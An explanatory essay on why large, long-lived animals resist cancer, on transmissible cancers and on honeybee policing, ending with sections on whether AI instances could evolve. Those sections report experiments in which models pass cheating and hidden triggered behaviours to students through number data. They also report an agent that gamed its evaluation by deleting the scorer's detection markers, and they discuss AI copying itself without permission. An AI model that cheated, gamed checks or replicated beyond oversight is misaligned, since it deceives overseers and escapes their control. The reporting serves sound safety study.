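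Elephants' extra TP53 copies could also have spread for a reason unrelated to cancer. Vollrath (2023), in *Uncoupling elephant TP53 and cancer*, notes that an elephant's testicles stay inside its body, where heat may damage the DNA of developing sperm. Extra p53 might have protected the germline, with cancer resistance as a by-product. Vincent Lynch, who worked on the 2016 study with Sulak, told Scientific American that it is hard to assess why a particular trait evolved.

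Other defences probably contribute. *Enhanced sensitivity, robust p21 activation, and sustained DNA repair responses* found that elephant cells can also stop dividing and repair their DNA after certain kinds of damage. *Rapid evolution of genes with anti-cancer functions* identified 496 genes that natural selection appears to have changed in the elephant lineage, though many of them may be unrelated to cancer.

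A strong response to damage also does not reliably predict low cancer rates in other animals. Compton and colleagues damaged cells from 15 species and found no statistically significant link between the cells' response and how often each species gets tumours. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to treat the elephant's defence as a general solution.

### Bowhead whale cells repair themselves well

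Bowhead whales can weigh more than 80 tonnes, but they have no extra copies of TP53. In 2025, Firsanov, Zacher and colleagues reported in *Evidence for improved DNA repair in long-lived bowhead whale* that the whales' cells need fewer mutations than human cells to become cancerous.

They altered fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, one change at a time. They then checked whether the cells could grow in a soft gel, where healthy fibroblasts do not multiply, and whether they formed tumours in mice. The table shows which changes were enough in each species. The mouse results come from earlier work.

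| Change to the cell | Mouse | Bowhead whale | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable p53 | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Lock the growth switch RAS on | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Disable RB | – | Needed | Needed |
| Switch on telomerase | – | Needed | Needed |
| Disable PP2A, an enzyme that restrains growth signals | – | – | Needed |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 5 |

These totals are not the same as *k* in the colon equation. Disabling p53 counts as one change here, although a natural lineage has to lose both copies of the gene. Also, most human cancers start in the cells that line organs, not in fibroblasts. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that bowheads resist cancer because their cells have more safeguards than ours.

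When Firsanov and colleagues exposed cells to several chemicals that damage DNA, bowhead whale cells gained fewer mutations than human cells. Damaged whale cells did not die more readily than human ones. Tumours grown from altered whale cells also had fewer new mutations than human or mouse tumours, and far fewer large rearrangements of DNA.

The main reason seems to be good repair of breaks in both strands of DNA. A cell can rejoin the loose ends but often loses some DNA in the process. When Firsanov and colleagues cut the same gene in mouse, cow, human and whale cells, the whale cells were the most likely to restore the original sequence and the least likely to delete a large piece.

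The whale cells also contained large amounts of CIRBP, a protein that cells make in response to cold. Humpback whales also have a lot of it and dolphins have some, but Firsanov and colleagues could barely detect it in the other mammals they examined. Adding the bowhead version to human cells doubled their rate of DNA repair, according to The New York Times (2025), and reducing CIRBP in whale cells made their repair worse. In human cells that already had all five cancer-causing changes, extra CIRBP slowed the growth of tumours but did not prevent them.

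Fruit flies with extra CIRBP lived longer and were more likely to survive a large dose of radiation. The human version worked at least as well as the whale version, so the whale's advantage may come from how much of the protein it makes. The flies' longer lives are weak evidence about cancer, because most cells in an adult fly no longer divide.

DNA repair has also improved in other long-lived animals. *Molecular evolution of animal aging* describes a comparison of 20 rodent species with maximum lifespans from three to over 40 years, in which the longer-lived species repaired double-strand breaks better. Paniagua and Joyce (2026), in *Insights into a long life without cancer*, cite signs of selection on repair genes in bats and in rockfish that live for more than a century.

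### Naked mole-rats stop dividing early

The naked mole-rat, an African rodent, is not much heavier than a mouse but can live for more than 30 years. Among the birds and mammals that Butler and colleagues studied, its level of cancer was the furthest below what their model predicted.

One of the naked mole-rat's defences involves *contact inhibition*, in which healthy cells stop dividing when they touch their neighbours. Sulak and colleagues describe this response as extremely sensitive in naked mole-rats, which would make it hard for a mutant cell to build up a dense growth. In 2013, Xiao Tian and others at the University of Rochester linked the response to hyaluronan, a sugary molecule that fills the space between cells. Naked mole-rats make unusually long chains of it. When the researchers removed these chains, the cells became easier to make cancerous.

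In 2020, Fazal Hadi and others at Cambridge disputed that the cells themselves are so resistant. They reported that standard cancer-causing genes could make naked mole-rat cells cancerous, and suggested that the animal's protection comes from its cells' surroundings or from its immune system. A later experiment supports some role for hyaluronan. Mice that carried the naked mole-rat's gene for making it got fewer tumours and lived slightly longer.

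Blind mole-rats, which are only distantly related to naked mole-rats, have another defence. When their cells multiply too much in a dish, large numbers of them die together. So these two small burrowing rodents evolved long lives and cancer resistance separately and by different means.

### Long-lived mammals mutate more slowly

Other animals besides whales have low mutation rates. Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2022), in *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals*, sequenced 208 bowel crypts from 56 animals across 16 species. Because the stem cells in a crypt have a fairly recent common ancestor, dividing the number of mutations they share by the animal's age gives a yearly mutation rate.

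A human crypt gained about 47 single-letter mutations a year and a mouse crypt about 796. Longer-lived species had lower yearly rates, and lifespan accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in rate among species. (Cagan and colleagues defined lifespan as the age by which 80 per cent of the animals that reached adulthood had died.) Lifespans differed 30-fold, but the number of mutations per cell at the end of life differed only about threefold, from roughly 1,800 to 5,400.

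Body mass explained almost none of the variation in mutation rate beyond what lifespan explained. A giraffe weighs about 23,000 times as much as a naked mole-rat, but the two have similar lifespans (24 and 25 years) and mutation rates (99 and 93 mutations a year). If a cancer needed six changes and a lower mutation rate were the only defence, the giraffe's rate would have to be about five times lower than the mole-rat's to offset its size. Giraffes must therefore have some other defence, perhaps additional tumour suppressors.

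The multistage model can explain this difference between size and lifespan. In the model, a longer life requires a proportionate cut in the mutation rate, or some substitute for that cut, while a larger body requires a much smaller cut. But avoiding cancer may not be the only reason long-lived animals have low mutation rates. Mutations may also contribute to ageing, and selection against ageing would produce the same pattern.

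Cells can lower their yearly mutation rate by dividing less often or by making fewer errors each time. Cagan and colleagues doubted that division rates explained their results, but they had data for only a few species. *Adult stem cell activity in naked mole rats for long-term tissue maintenance* later estimated that bowel stem cells divide about 181 times a year in mice and 50 times in humans. If all mutations arise during division, a mouse cell gains about 4.4 per division, a naked mole-rat cell about two and a human cell about one. Both explanations then seem partly right, since a human bowel cell divides less often than a mouse's and makes fewer errors per division.

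The pattern may not hold in every tissue. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* describes a similar study of blood stem cells, in which humans again had a lower yearly mutation rate than mice but ended life with many more mutations. Compton and colleagues found more tumours in species with higher mutation rates, which gives some direct support for a link between the two, but they had data on only nine species.

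These results allow a rough check on whether good repair alone could protect a bowhead. If a bowhead has 1,000 times as many colon stem cells as a person, they divide as often as ours, and a cancer needs six changes in either species, the bowhead's error rate must be about seven times lower than ours for its risk at age 200 to equal a person's at 90. If bowhead cells need only five changes while ours need six, the rate must be about 19 times lower. Extending Cagan and colleagues' trend to a 200-year lifespan gives a rate only about three times lower. Unless bowheads do much better than the trend, they also need other protection, such as stem cells that divide more slowly.

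### How the defences evolved

Nunney argued in 1999 that large and long-lived animals evolved better defences against cancer through natural selection. When a species evolves a larger body or a longer breeding life, more of its members die of cancer before they finish reproducing. Those with somewhat better defences leave more descendants, so the defences spread. The same selection happens again with each further increase in size.

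Suppose that cancer kills one animal in 1,000 before it can breed, and that a gene variant halves this risk. Animals with the variant would leave only 0.05 per cent more offspring than the others. Ignoring chance, the variant would take about 18,000 generations to grow from 1 to 99 per cent of the population, and it would not spread if it reduced fertility by 0.1 per cent. Suppose instead that the species becomes 100 times heavier and the risk rises to 10 per cent. Animals with the same variant would then leave 5.6 per cent more offspring, and the variant would spread to 99 per cent of the population in about 170 generations.

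As the defence spreads, the risk falls and the selection pressure weakens again. This is why selection keeps cancer fairly rare in large and small animals alike but does not eliminate it. Selection also does little about cancers that appear after an animal has finished breeding and raising its young. And it works only because other animals replace those that die, whereas a singleton would have nothing to replace it.

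Nunney cites several findings that fit the theory. Among 15 rodent species, the larger ones suppressed telomerase more strongly in their fibroblasts. The theory also predicts that tissues whose stem cells divide often should need more protection, but that selection should maintain it only during the breeding years. Data on ten human cancers matched this prediction, with cancer rising faster in these tissues than in others after reproduction had ended. Large dogs may lack defences suited to their size because breeders produced them within a few centuries, which left little time for better defences to evolve.

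The zoo records that Butler and colleagues analysed may reflect this history. They associated fast changes in size with a 56 per cent reduction in cancer for the Asian elephant, but only a 12 per cent reduction for the long-haired fruit bat, which is over 30,000 times lighter. They found no such association in amphibians or reptiles, and speculate that these animals need looser control of cell growth because some regrow lost limbs.

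The result is consistent with larger size leading to better defences, but it is a correlation and cannot show which came first. A lineage that already had good defences could have evolved large bodies quickly because cancer did not hold it back. A third factor, such as a change in diet or in the length of pregnancy, could also have affected both size and cancer. Butler and colleagues did not measure defences in this analysis.

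Even if the association is causal, it explains little of the elephant's resistance to cancer. A 56 per cent reduction makes cancer about 2.3 times rarer, but the simple multistage formula predicts that an elephant should have more than a million times a hyrax's risk.

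## Do rogue lineages arise outside single bodies?

Almost every tumour dies with its host, but the cells of a few cancers can move to another animal and grow there. In these *transmissible cancers*, the infectious agent is the living cancer cell, not a virus that causes cancer. Tumours in thousands of animals can therefore belong to one lineage, which began in an animal that died long ago. A similar rogue lineage has arisen among honeybees, but its members are whole insects.

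### A dog tumour thousands of years old

Canine transmissible venereal tumour usually grows on a dog's genitals. When two dogs mate, living tumour cells can pass from one to the other and start a new tumour. *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* describes experiments in which the tumour grew for one to three months and then stopped or shrank. It rarely kills, except in puppies and dogs with weak immune systems.

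Baez-Ortega, Gori and colleagues (2019), in *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage*, sequenced the protein-coding DNA of 546 of these tumours from 43 countries. They excluded any variant that also appeared in the healthy tissue of 495 host dogs, which left the mutations that had almost certainly arisen in the tumour. These mutations form a family tree with a single root. The founder dog probably lived in Asia, and one kind of mutation, which builds up at a steady rate, dates it to between 4,000 and 8,500 years ago. The tumour reached the Americas about 500 years ago and later spread around the world, most likely with dogs on ships.

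The lineage now has about two million mutations, roughly the number of inherited differences between some pairs of dogs. Yet Baez-Ortega and colleagues found little sign that it is still adapting. Protein-altering mutations are about as common, relative to silent ones, as expected by chance. Selection has removed harmful mutations mainly from genes that a cell cannot live without. Vets have routinely treated the tumour with the drug vincristine since the 1980s, but the researchers found no resistance mutations that had arisen repeatedly.

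The tumour may even be deteriorating. Its cells reproduce without sex, so they cannot shed harmful mutations by mixing their genes with those of healthier cells. Taking fresh mitochondria from its hosts is a partial remedy, and *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* reports that the tumour has done this at least five times.

### Two tumours in Tasmanian devils

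Tasmanian devils are marsupials that often bite one another's faces when they compete for food or mates, and these bites spread two separate cancers. In *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils*, Stammnitz, Gori and colleagues (2023) compared 78 genomes of the first cancer and 41 of the second. They estimate that the first began in a female in about 1986 and the second in a male in about 2011. Nobody noticed the first cancer until 1996, although biologists had examined several hundred devils in the area during those ten years.

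Both cancers are usually fatal. Storfer, Beer and colleagues report in *The devil in more detail* (2025) that devil populations at nine infected sites fell by an average of 77 per cent. Early models predicted extinction, but devils still live throughout their range, partly because the disease develops slowly enough for many infected females to breed again.

Devils also seem to be adapting. Storfer and colleagues cite signs of recent selection at 186 places in the devil genome and a growing number of wild devils whose tumours have shrunk without treatment. In another study, particular combinations of devil and tumour genes explained about 32 per cent of the variation in how quickly devils became infected, compared with 12 per cent for devil genes alone and 8 per cent for tumour genes alone. These are statistical associations, and biologists have confirmed the effects of few of the genes by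 experiment.

Two computer models give Tasmanian devils similar chances of surviving the next 50 generations. In the earlier model, devils survived in 79 per cent of simulations, usually because the tumour died out. In the newer model, which allows both devils and tumours to evolve, devils survived in 77 per cent, more often alongside the tumour.

Researchers disagree about whether the first tumour has reached a stable coexistence with its host. In 2020, Patton and others estimated that each infected devil had once infected about 3.5 others but now infected only about one. *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism* disputes this. Storfer and colleagues concede that the 2020 estimate relied on too high a mutation rate but say that a corrected analysis gives the same result.

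### Contagious cancers in water

Clams, mussels and related shellfish get transmissible cancers that resemble leukaemia. The cancer cells multiply in the animal's circulating fluid, and some escape into the sea. Hart, Yonemitsu and colleagues (2023), in *Centuries of genome instability and evolution in soft-shell clam, Mya arenaria*, report that these cells can survive in seawater for days to weeks, and estimate that the soft-shell clam's cancer is about 420 years old, and at least 187. *A single clonal lineage of transmissible cancer* describes a mussel cancer that has spread to two other species and reached both sides of the Atlantic.

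The soft-shell clam's cancer once infected up to 90 per cent of clams in some places on the Atlantic coast of North America. It now infects about 1 to 5 per cent there, and in roughly half of these clams it never becomes severe. When it reached the Pacific coast, it spread quickly. Weinandt, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Atlantic to Pacific*, found it in 45 per cent of the clams they tested at one site in Washington State in 2022 and 81 per cent in 2024. They used genetic markers to trace it to the Atlantic coast of the United States. The contrast suggests that Atlantic clams have evolved some protection, although other differences between the two coasts could also explain it.

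In July 2026, the University of Vermont announced the first known transmissible cancer in a fish, the brown bullhead catfish. It is a melanoma, and the researchers suspect that it spreads when the fish crowd together to spawn. In the lake where the researchers first studied the cancer, more than 30 per cent of larger catfish had dark skin patches between 2014 and 2020, according to *Melanoma and other melanistic lesions in brown bullhead Ameiurus nebulosus* (2026), though not every patch was a melanoma.

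### Why so few cancers spread

Many dogs get cancer, but biologists know of only one cancer that has spread from dog to dog. Hart, Garrett and colleagues (2024), in *Gene expression in soft-shell clam (Mya arenaria) transmissible cancer reveals survival mechanisms*, identify two main barriers to such spread. A cancer cell must reach a new host alive and then avoid rejection by that host's immune system.

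Rejection by a new host is harder for a tumour to survive than immune surveillance in its own body. The molecules that display protein fragments to T cells differ between individuals, so T cells usually attack another animal's tissue as foreign. The first devil tumour avoids this by switching off the genes for many of these molecules. Their absence should provoke natural killer cells, but evidently these cells don't reliably stop the tumour. The second tumour usually keeps its display molecules, and Stammnitz and colleagues suggest that it survives because they closely resemble those of its hosts.

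The second tumour infects males more often than females, perhaps because females' immune systems recognise proteins from its Y chromosome. Stammnitz and colleagues found that the tumour had lost this chromosome five separate times, which might help it infect females. But an ordinary devil cancer had lost its Y chromosome too, so the losses may have nothing to do with immunity.

In humans, cancer can pass from one person to another when only some of the barriers fall. A transplanted organ can carry the donor's cancer, and the recipient takes drugs that prevent rejection. Beata Ujvari, a geneticist at Deakin University, told Science Media Centre Spain that this happens to about 0.04 per cent of people who receive a solid organ. Elizabeth Murchison, who studies transmissible cancers at Cambridge, said that almost all human cases stop at the second person. The transplant moves the cancer into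 the recipient, but the cancer then has no way to reach a third person.

Some suspected transmissible cancers have turned out to be ordinary ones. *Genotype data not consistent with clonal transmission of sea turtle fibropapillomatosis* found that tumours in sea turtles and goldfish matched their hosts' DNA. *No evidence for clonal transmission of urogenital carcinoma in California sea lions* (Ní Leathlobhair, Gulland and colleagues, 2017) also found no evidence of transmission. But the number of known transmissible lineages has risen from eight in 2019 to at least 14, mostly because biologists have tested more shellfish. The true number is probably higher, because biologists are unlikely to notice a lineage that infects a few animals and dies out.

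### From part of a body to an independent population

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues that living things constantly produce new components from within, such as duplicated genes or, in humans, tools and languages, and that nearly all of these remain dependent on whatever produced them. Transmissible cancers are an exception. They start as part of an animal but become separate populations, with their own variation, reproduction and inheritance. The dog tumour supports this claim, but it also shows that an independent lineage can last for thousands of years with very little further adaptation.

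Rainey adds that such a lineage need not remain harmful. In experiments with bacteria, sticky cells form a mat on the surface of a liquid, where oxygen is plentiful. Mutants that make no glue benefit from the mat but weaken it until it collapses. These mutants can also swim away, and if some of their descendants become sticky again, they start new mats. Under the right conditions, the mutants thus serve as a kind of germline for the group.

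Rainey then considers AI systems that could reproduce and evolve by themselves. Their interests might diverge from those of humans. Rainey suggests that keeping the two aligned would require measures such as sanctions or policing, which honeybees already do to one another.

### How honeybees police one another

A honeybee colony usually has one queen and tens of thousands of female workers. The queen lays nearly all the eggs, and her chemical signals keep most workers' ovaries inactive, so a worker is a little like a somatic cell. But *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* notes that some workers lay eggs anyway. Workers do not normally mate, and their unfertilised eggs usually develop into males.

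Workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, a behaviour called *worker policing*. The entomologist Kirk Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7 per cent of a colony's male eggs but are the mothers of only about one adult male in 1,000.

In 1988 the biologist Francis Ratnieks explained how policing could evolve. The chance that a male carries a particular one of a worker's genes is 50 per cent if he is her own son and 25 per cent if he is the queen's. If he is another worker's son, the average chance is

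1/8 + 1/(4*n*),

where *n* is the number of males with which the queen mated, assuming that each fathered an equal share of the workers. With one mate the chance is 37.5 per cent, with two it is 25 per cent, and with ten it is 15 per cent. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males. A worker therefore does best by laying eggs herself, but she passes on more of her genes by helping to raise the queen's sons than by helping to raise other workers' sons.

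Relatedness may not fully explain policing. European hornet workers also police one another, although their queens usually mate only once. Policing could benefit a colony simply because workers that lay eggs do less work.

### A clone that takes over colonies

Workers of the Cape honeybee, which lives in the far south of South Africa, can have daughters without mating. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* reports that more than 99 per cent of their unfertilised eggs become female, compared with less than 1 per cent in other honeybees. Two nuclei fuse as the egg forms, giving it the two sets of chromosomes a female needs. The daughter is nearly a clone of her mother and can lay eggs of the same kind. A Cape worker can therefore found a lineage of egg-laying workers, whereas other honeybee workers that cheat by laying eggs have sons, which cannot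 lay eggs themselves.

Around 1990, beekeepers moved Cape colonies north into the range of another subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*, and Cape workers entered the local hives. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* describes how the invaders' ovaries become active, and how they produce a scent like a queen's and lay eggs. The colony loses its own queen, the invaders' daughters gradually take over, and the colony dies.

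South African beekeepers have lost thousands of colonies a year in this way. The parasitic workers have spread across about 275,000 square kilometres, and genetic evidence indicates that they all descend from a single worker. Cape workers differ genetically in how strongly they dominate reproduction, so competition probably favoured this lineage over others that invaded.

In 2002, Stephen Martin and others reported that the clone's eggs largely escape the policing that ought to stop them. Host workers removed these eggs much less readily than other workers' eggs, probably because the clone's eggs resemble a queen's. Host colonies have some resistance, and they respond more strongly to a second invasion than to the first.

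Also in 2002, the biologist Benjamin Oldroyd called the Cape clone a "social cancer". Like the transmissible cancers, the clone differs heritably from the cooperating members of the group, can keep reproducing, and has some way to avoid recognition.

| Lineage | Heritable difference | How it keeps reproducing | Why hosts often fail to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog tumour | Changes to RB1 and several other cancer genes | Passes between mating dogs | Appears to show fewer display molecules at first |
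| First devil tumour | Rearranged chromosomes, which probably damaged a gene called LZTR1 | Spreads through bites | Switches off genes for display molecules |
| Second devil tumour | Extra copies of a growth gene, PDGFRA | Spreads through bites | Has display molecules like its hosts' |
| Soft-shell clam cancer | Unstable genome with many extra copies of genes | Travels through seawater | Poorly understood |
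| Cape honeybee clone | Ability to produce daughters without mating | Enters other colonies and lays eggs | Smells like a queen and lays eggs that escape policing |

The bee case resembles ordinary cancer less than Oldroyd's phrase suggests, because the clone did not arise in the colonies it destroys. Its founder belonged to another subspecies, and people brought the two subspecies together. The clone shows that a rogue lineage can consist of whole animals, but not that a colony tends to produce one from its own members.

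In 1994, Oldroyd and others described an Australian colony that comes closer to an internal revolt. Although the colony had a healthy queen, most of its males were the sons of workers, and most of those workers had the same father. The tendency to lay eggs was heritable and had arisen inside the colony. But these workers produced only males, so the trait could reach new workers only if one of those males mated with a queen.

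## Would the copies of one AI evolve as cells do?

The egg-laying workers in the Australian honeybee colony had inherited a selfish trait but could not easily pass it to new workers. An AI instance that put its own ends before the common goal would have the same difficulty. It could found a rogue lineage only if later instances inherited the trait from it and if its behaviour increased their number.

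Large populations of instances already exist. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a report by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that roughly 10,000 agents worked at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026. An *agent* is an instance that works through a task in many steps and can use tools, such as a web browser. Whether such a population can evolve depends on the three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction.

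### Which differences outlast an instance?

Instances of one model normally have identical weights and differ mainly in their contexts. These contexts vary a lot, but most of that variation is lost when an instance ends and the next one starts from the stored weights.

Some differences last longer. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code and policies as things an AI system could pass on. An *adapter* is a small file that changes how a model behaves without changing its original weights, and every instance that an operator starts with it has the change. An agent can also save notes in a memory that later instances read, and it writes the instructions for any helper it starts. Agents can take up goals from one another's messages too, although this is closer to infection than to inheritance.

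Rana and Singh point to a recent system called Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, memory, skills and helpers during one long run, with no reset. Differences can build up in such a system for as long as the run lasts.

Computers copy files almost without error, whereas a human bowel stem cell gains roughly one mutation each time it divides. Digital inheritance can therefore be more faithful than a cell's, but copying alone creates almost no variants. New variants have to come from retraining, what the instances write, or changes someone makes deliberately.

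### Can a trait travel through training data?

Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote, a practice called *distillation*. An instance's behaviour can therefore influence the weights of later models. The equivalent in a body would be a change in a skin cell that reached the eggs or sperm.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and others found that a trait can travel this way even in text that has nothing to do with it. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models, as follows:

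1. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They threw away every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

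With the most favourable settings for one version of the test, student models of a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of their answers, compared with 9 per cent for the original model.

A fondness for wolves is harmless, so *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a teacher could also pass on cheating. In the experiment, a model plays chess against a program it can beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the record of the position. The researchers altered the teacher's internal activity so that it tried to cheat in every game, then had it write 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on those numbers also began to cheat.

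| Model | Games in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| Altered teacher | 100% |
| Students trained on the altered teacher's numbers | 58.3% |
| Original model | 10.9% |
| Students trained on numbers from an unaltered or randomly altered teacher | At most 7.3% |

The students won 43.2 per cent of their games. The researchers had given them the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely continuations at each step, as well as the numbers themselves. A company that trains its own models would have these probabilities, unlike an outsider who copied text from the internet.

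Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained only on number sequences, gave French answers to 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. So a trait can pass to a student together with the condition that triggers it, and a test that didn't include that condition would miss the trait.

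### Why does the transfer work, and when does it fail?

While a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers called activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts this state. If *h* stands for the activations and *x* for a prompt, the shift is

*v*<sub>teacher</sub> = average over *x* of [*h*(trait instruction + *x*) − *h*(neutral instruction + *x*)].

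They then measured *v*<sub>student</sub>, the shift that training had caused in the student's activations, by comparing the trained and untrained models under the neutral instruction. As training went on, the direction of *v*<sub>student</sub> grew closer to that of *v*<sub>teacher</sub>. The trait almost entirely failed to pass to the student when the researchers removed *v*<sub>teacher</sub> from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, but it did pass when they added *v*<sub>teacher</sub> to a model that had no instruction about the animal.

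The shift makes the teacher favour cats and also slightly changes which numbers it favours. A student that learns to match the numbers acquires the shift, and so comes to favour cats too. The transfer mostly works between copies of the same model because different models represent cats and numbers differently. Cloud and others found that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which another company makes. Unfortunately, a unified AI system would consist of closely related models, among which the transfer works best.

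Nief and colleagues nevertheless consider the effect fragile. They trained their students with a common method called LoRA, which keeps a large table of weights, *W*<sub>0</sub>, fixed and adds the product of two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*:

*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

Here *α* sets the strength of the addition and *r*, the rank, sets its size. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, an addition of rank 8 has 64,000 numbers to train instead of 16 million. The preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Removing the opening instruction that the students had seen in training cut mentions of wolves from 50 per cent to 13 per cent.

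Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. The cheating experiment does not resolve this objection, because Dubiński and colleagues trained all their students with LoRA. But LoRA is popular and takes little compute, and instances of one system might well share an opening instruction, so the conditions for transfer are not unusual.

Other experiments show that transfer is uneven. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight new training tasks it tried, but when the task was summarising text, a preference for whales transferred almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested favourite colours and found that a student sometimes picks up a trait similar to the teacher's more strongly than the teacher's actual trait.

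A teacher model can pass on a trait without writing the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a judge model scored a student's answers, and the judge's trait could pass to the student through the scores alone. This happened with some pairs of traits and some students but not with others.

Unreliable inheritance limits what selection can do. Suppose that instances with a rare trait leave a proportion *s* more successors than other instances, and that a share *h* of those successors inherit the trait. It becomes more common only if

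(1 + *s*) × *h* > 1.

Fast copiers with a 10 per cent advantage can take over a population if their copies are also fast copiers, but they would die out if fewer than 91 per cent were. If only 58 per cent inherited the trait, its carriers would need an advantage of more than 72 per cent to spread. The chess figure of 58.3 per cent is only a loose guide to *h*, because it measures how often the students cheated, not how many became cheats. A note in a shared memory is copied exactly, so even a tiny advantage could let it spread.

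### What decides how many successors an instance has?

Most AI instances in 2026 do not meet the third condition. When a customer opens a conversation, a scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, starts an instance to handle it, and the instance ends when the work is done. Neither a lazy instance nor a diligent one leaves offspring, and the next customer gets a new instance from the same file. Customers who dislike a model may go elsewhere, and its operator will then run fewer copies, but this is selection among models, not among instances with the same weights.

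The situation changes when agents can start other agents. Imagine 1,000 agents that hand their notes to their successors. In ten of them, the notes contain a harmless-looking line that leads the reader to ask for slightly more helpers than the job requires. If the scheduler gives every agent exactly one successor, the line stays in 1 per cent of the notes. Suppose instead that the scheduler grants such requests, every helper receives its parent's notes, and the total stays at 1,000. If agents with the line then have 10 per cent more successors than those without it, the line will be in about half the notes after 50 rounds, even if no agent wants descendants or notices that it has them.

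Training can have a similar result. If developers train the next model on the outputs that score well, the instances that produced those outputs have more influence on the next generation. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which rewards adjust a model's weights, is harder to describe as reproduction. It favours some behaviours over others by altering one file, and the rewarded instances leave no copies of themselves.

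The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Jenny Zhang and others described in 2025, meets all three conditions by design. It keeps an archive of coding agents that share one language model but differ in the code around it, such as their prompts and tools. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that have scored well and have few offspring. The language model then rewrites the parent's code to make a child, which takes a set of programming tests and joins the archive if it works. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on a benchmark of real software bugs rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

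The philosopher Maarten Boudry regards the Darwin Gödel Machine as ordinary breeding. He points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that humans chose the benchmarks, so humans still determine which agents have offspring. But a score can reward something its designers did not want. In a separate experiment, Zhang and others scored agents on whether they avoided inventing the results of tests they had never run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented results.

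The table applies the three conditions to several ways of running AI instances.

| Arrangement | Lasting differences between instances? | Do successors inherit them? | Can behaviour change the number of successors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without memory | No | No | No, demand sets the number |
| Assistant that keeps notes on one user | Yes | Only that user's later instances | Barely |
| Agents that start and brief their own helpers | Yes | Yes, through notes and instructions | Yes, unless the number of helpers is fixed |
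| New models trained on selected outputs | Yes | Partly and unreliably | Indirectly, through the choice of outputs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, in the agents' code | Yes | Yes, through benchmark scores |
| Agents that copy themselves without permission | Only if the copies come to differ | Yes | Yes |

Rana and Singh propose that regulators make a similar check on real systems by asking, "Can this system become a lineage?" Regulators would look for five properties: the ability to create instances, inheritance, sources of variation, selection pressures, and access to outside resources such as cloud computers.

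### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon appear. In their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They warn that selfish copying in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

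One of their examples is Tierra, a computer world that the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray's first program had 80 instructions. Mutants with only 45 soon appeared. They could not copy themselves, so they used their neighbours' copying code. Nobody had designed or rewarded these parasites, but they were shorter and so took less time to copy.

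Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that human breeders could keep AI safe either. Farmers have selected cows for milk and sheep for wool, which did not make the animals better at escaping. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that AI developers, by contrast, select for intelligence, which could make their systems better at deceiving people. Imperfect control also favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. A system does not have to be cleverer than humans to do harm, since even the rabies virus can manipulate a mammal's behaviour.

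Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich had already defended a more reassuring position in *The Selfish Machine?*, a response to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argued that natural selection would give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Boudry and Friederich reply that meeting the conditions for evolution does not by itself make anything selfish. Wolves and lapdogs both evolved, but people controlled only the lapdogs' breeding. AI companies, customers and regulators favour systems that are helpful and obedient, sometimes to the point of flattery, so Boudry and Friederich describe present AI as domesticated. They agree that AI would be a grave danger if it went feral, meaning that it reproduced in the wild without human supervision.

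In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry agrees with the biologists that the debate on AI risk focuses too much on human-level intelligence and too little on evolution. He and the biologists disagree mainly about whether current AI is close to escaping domestication.

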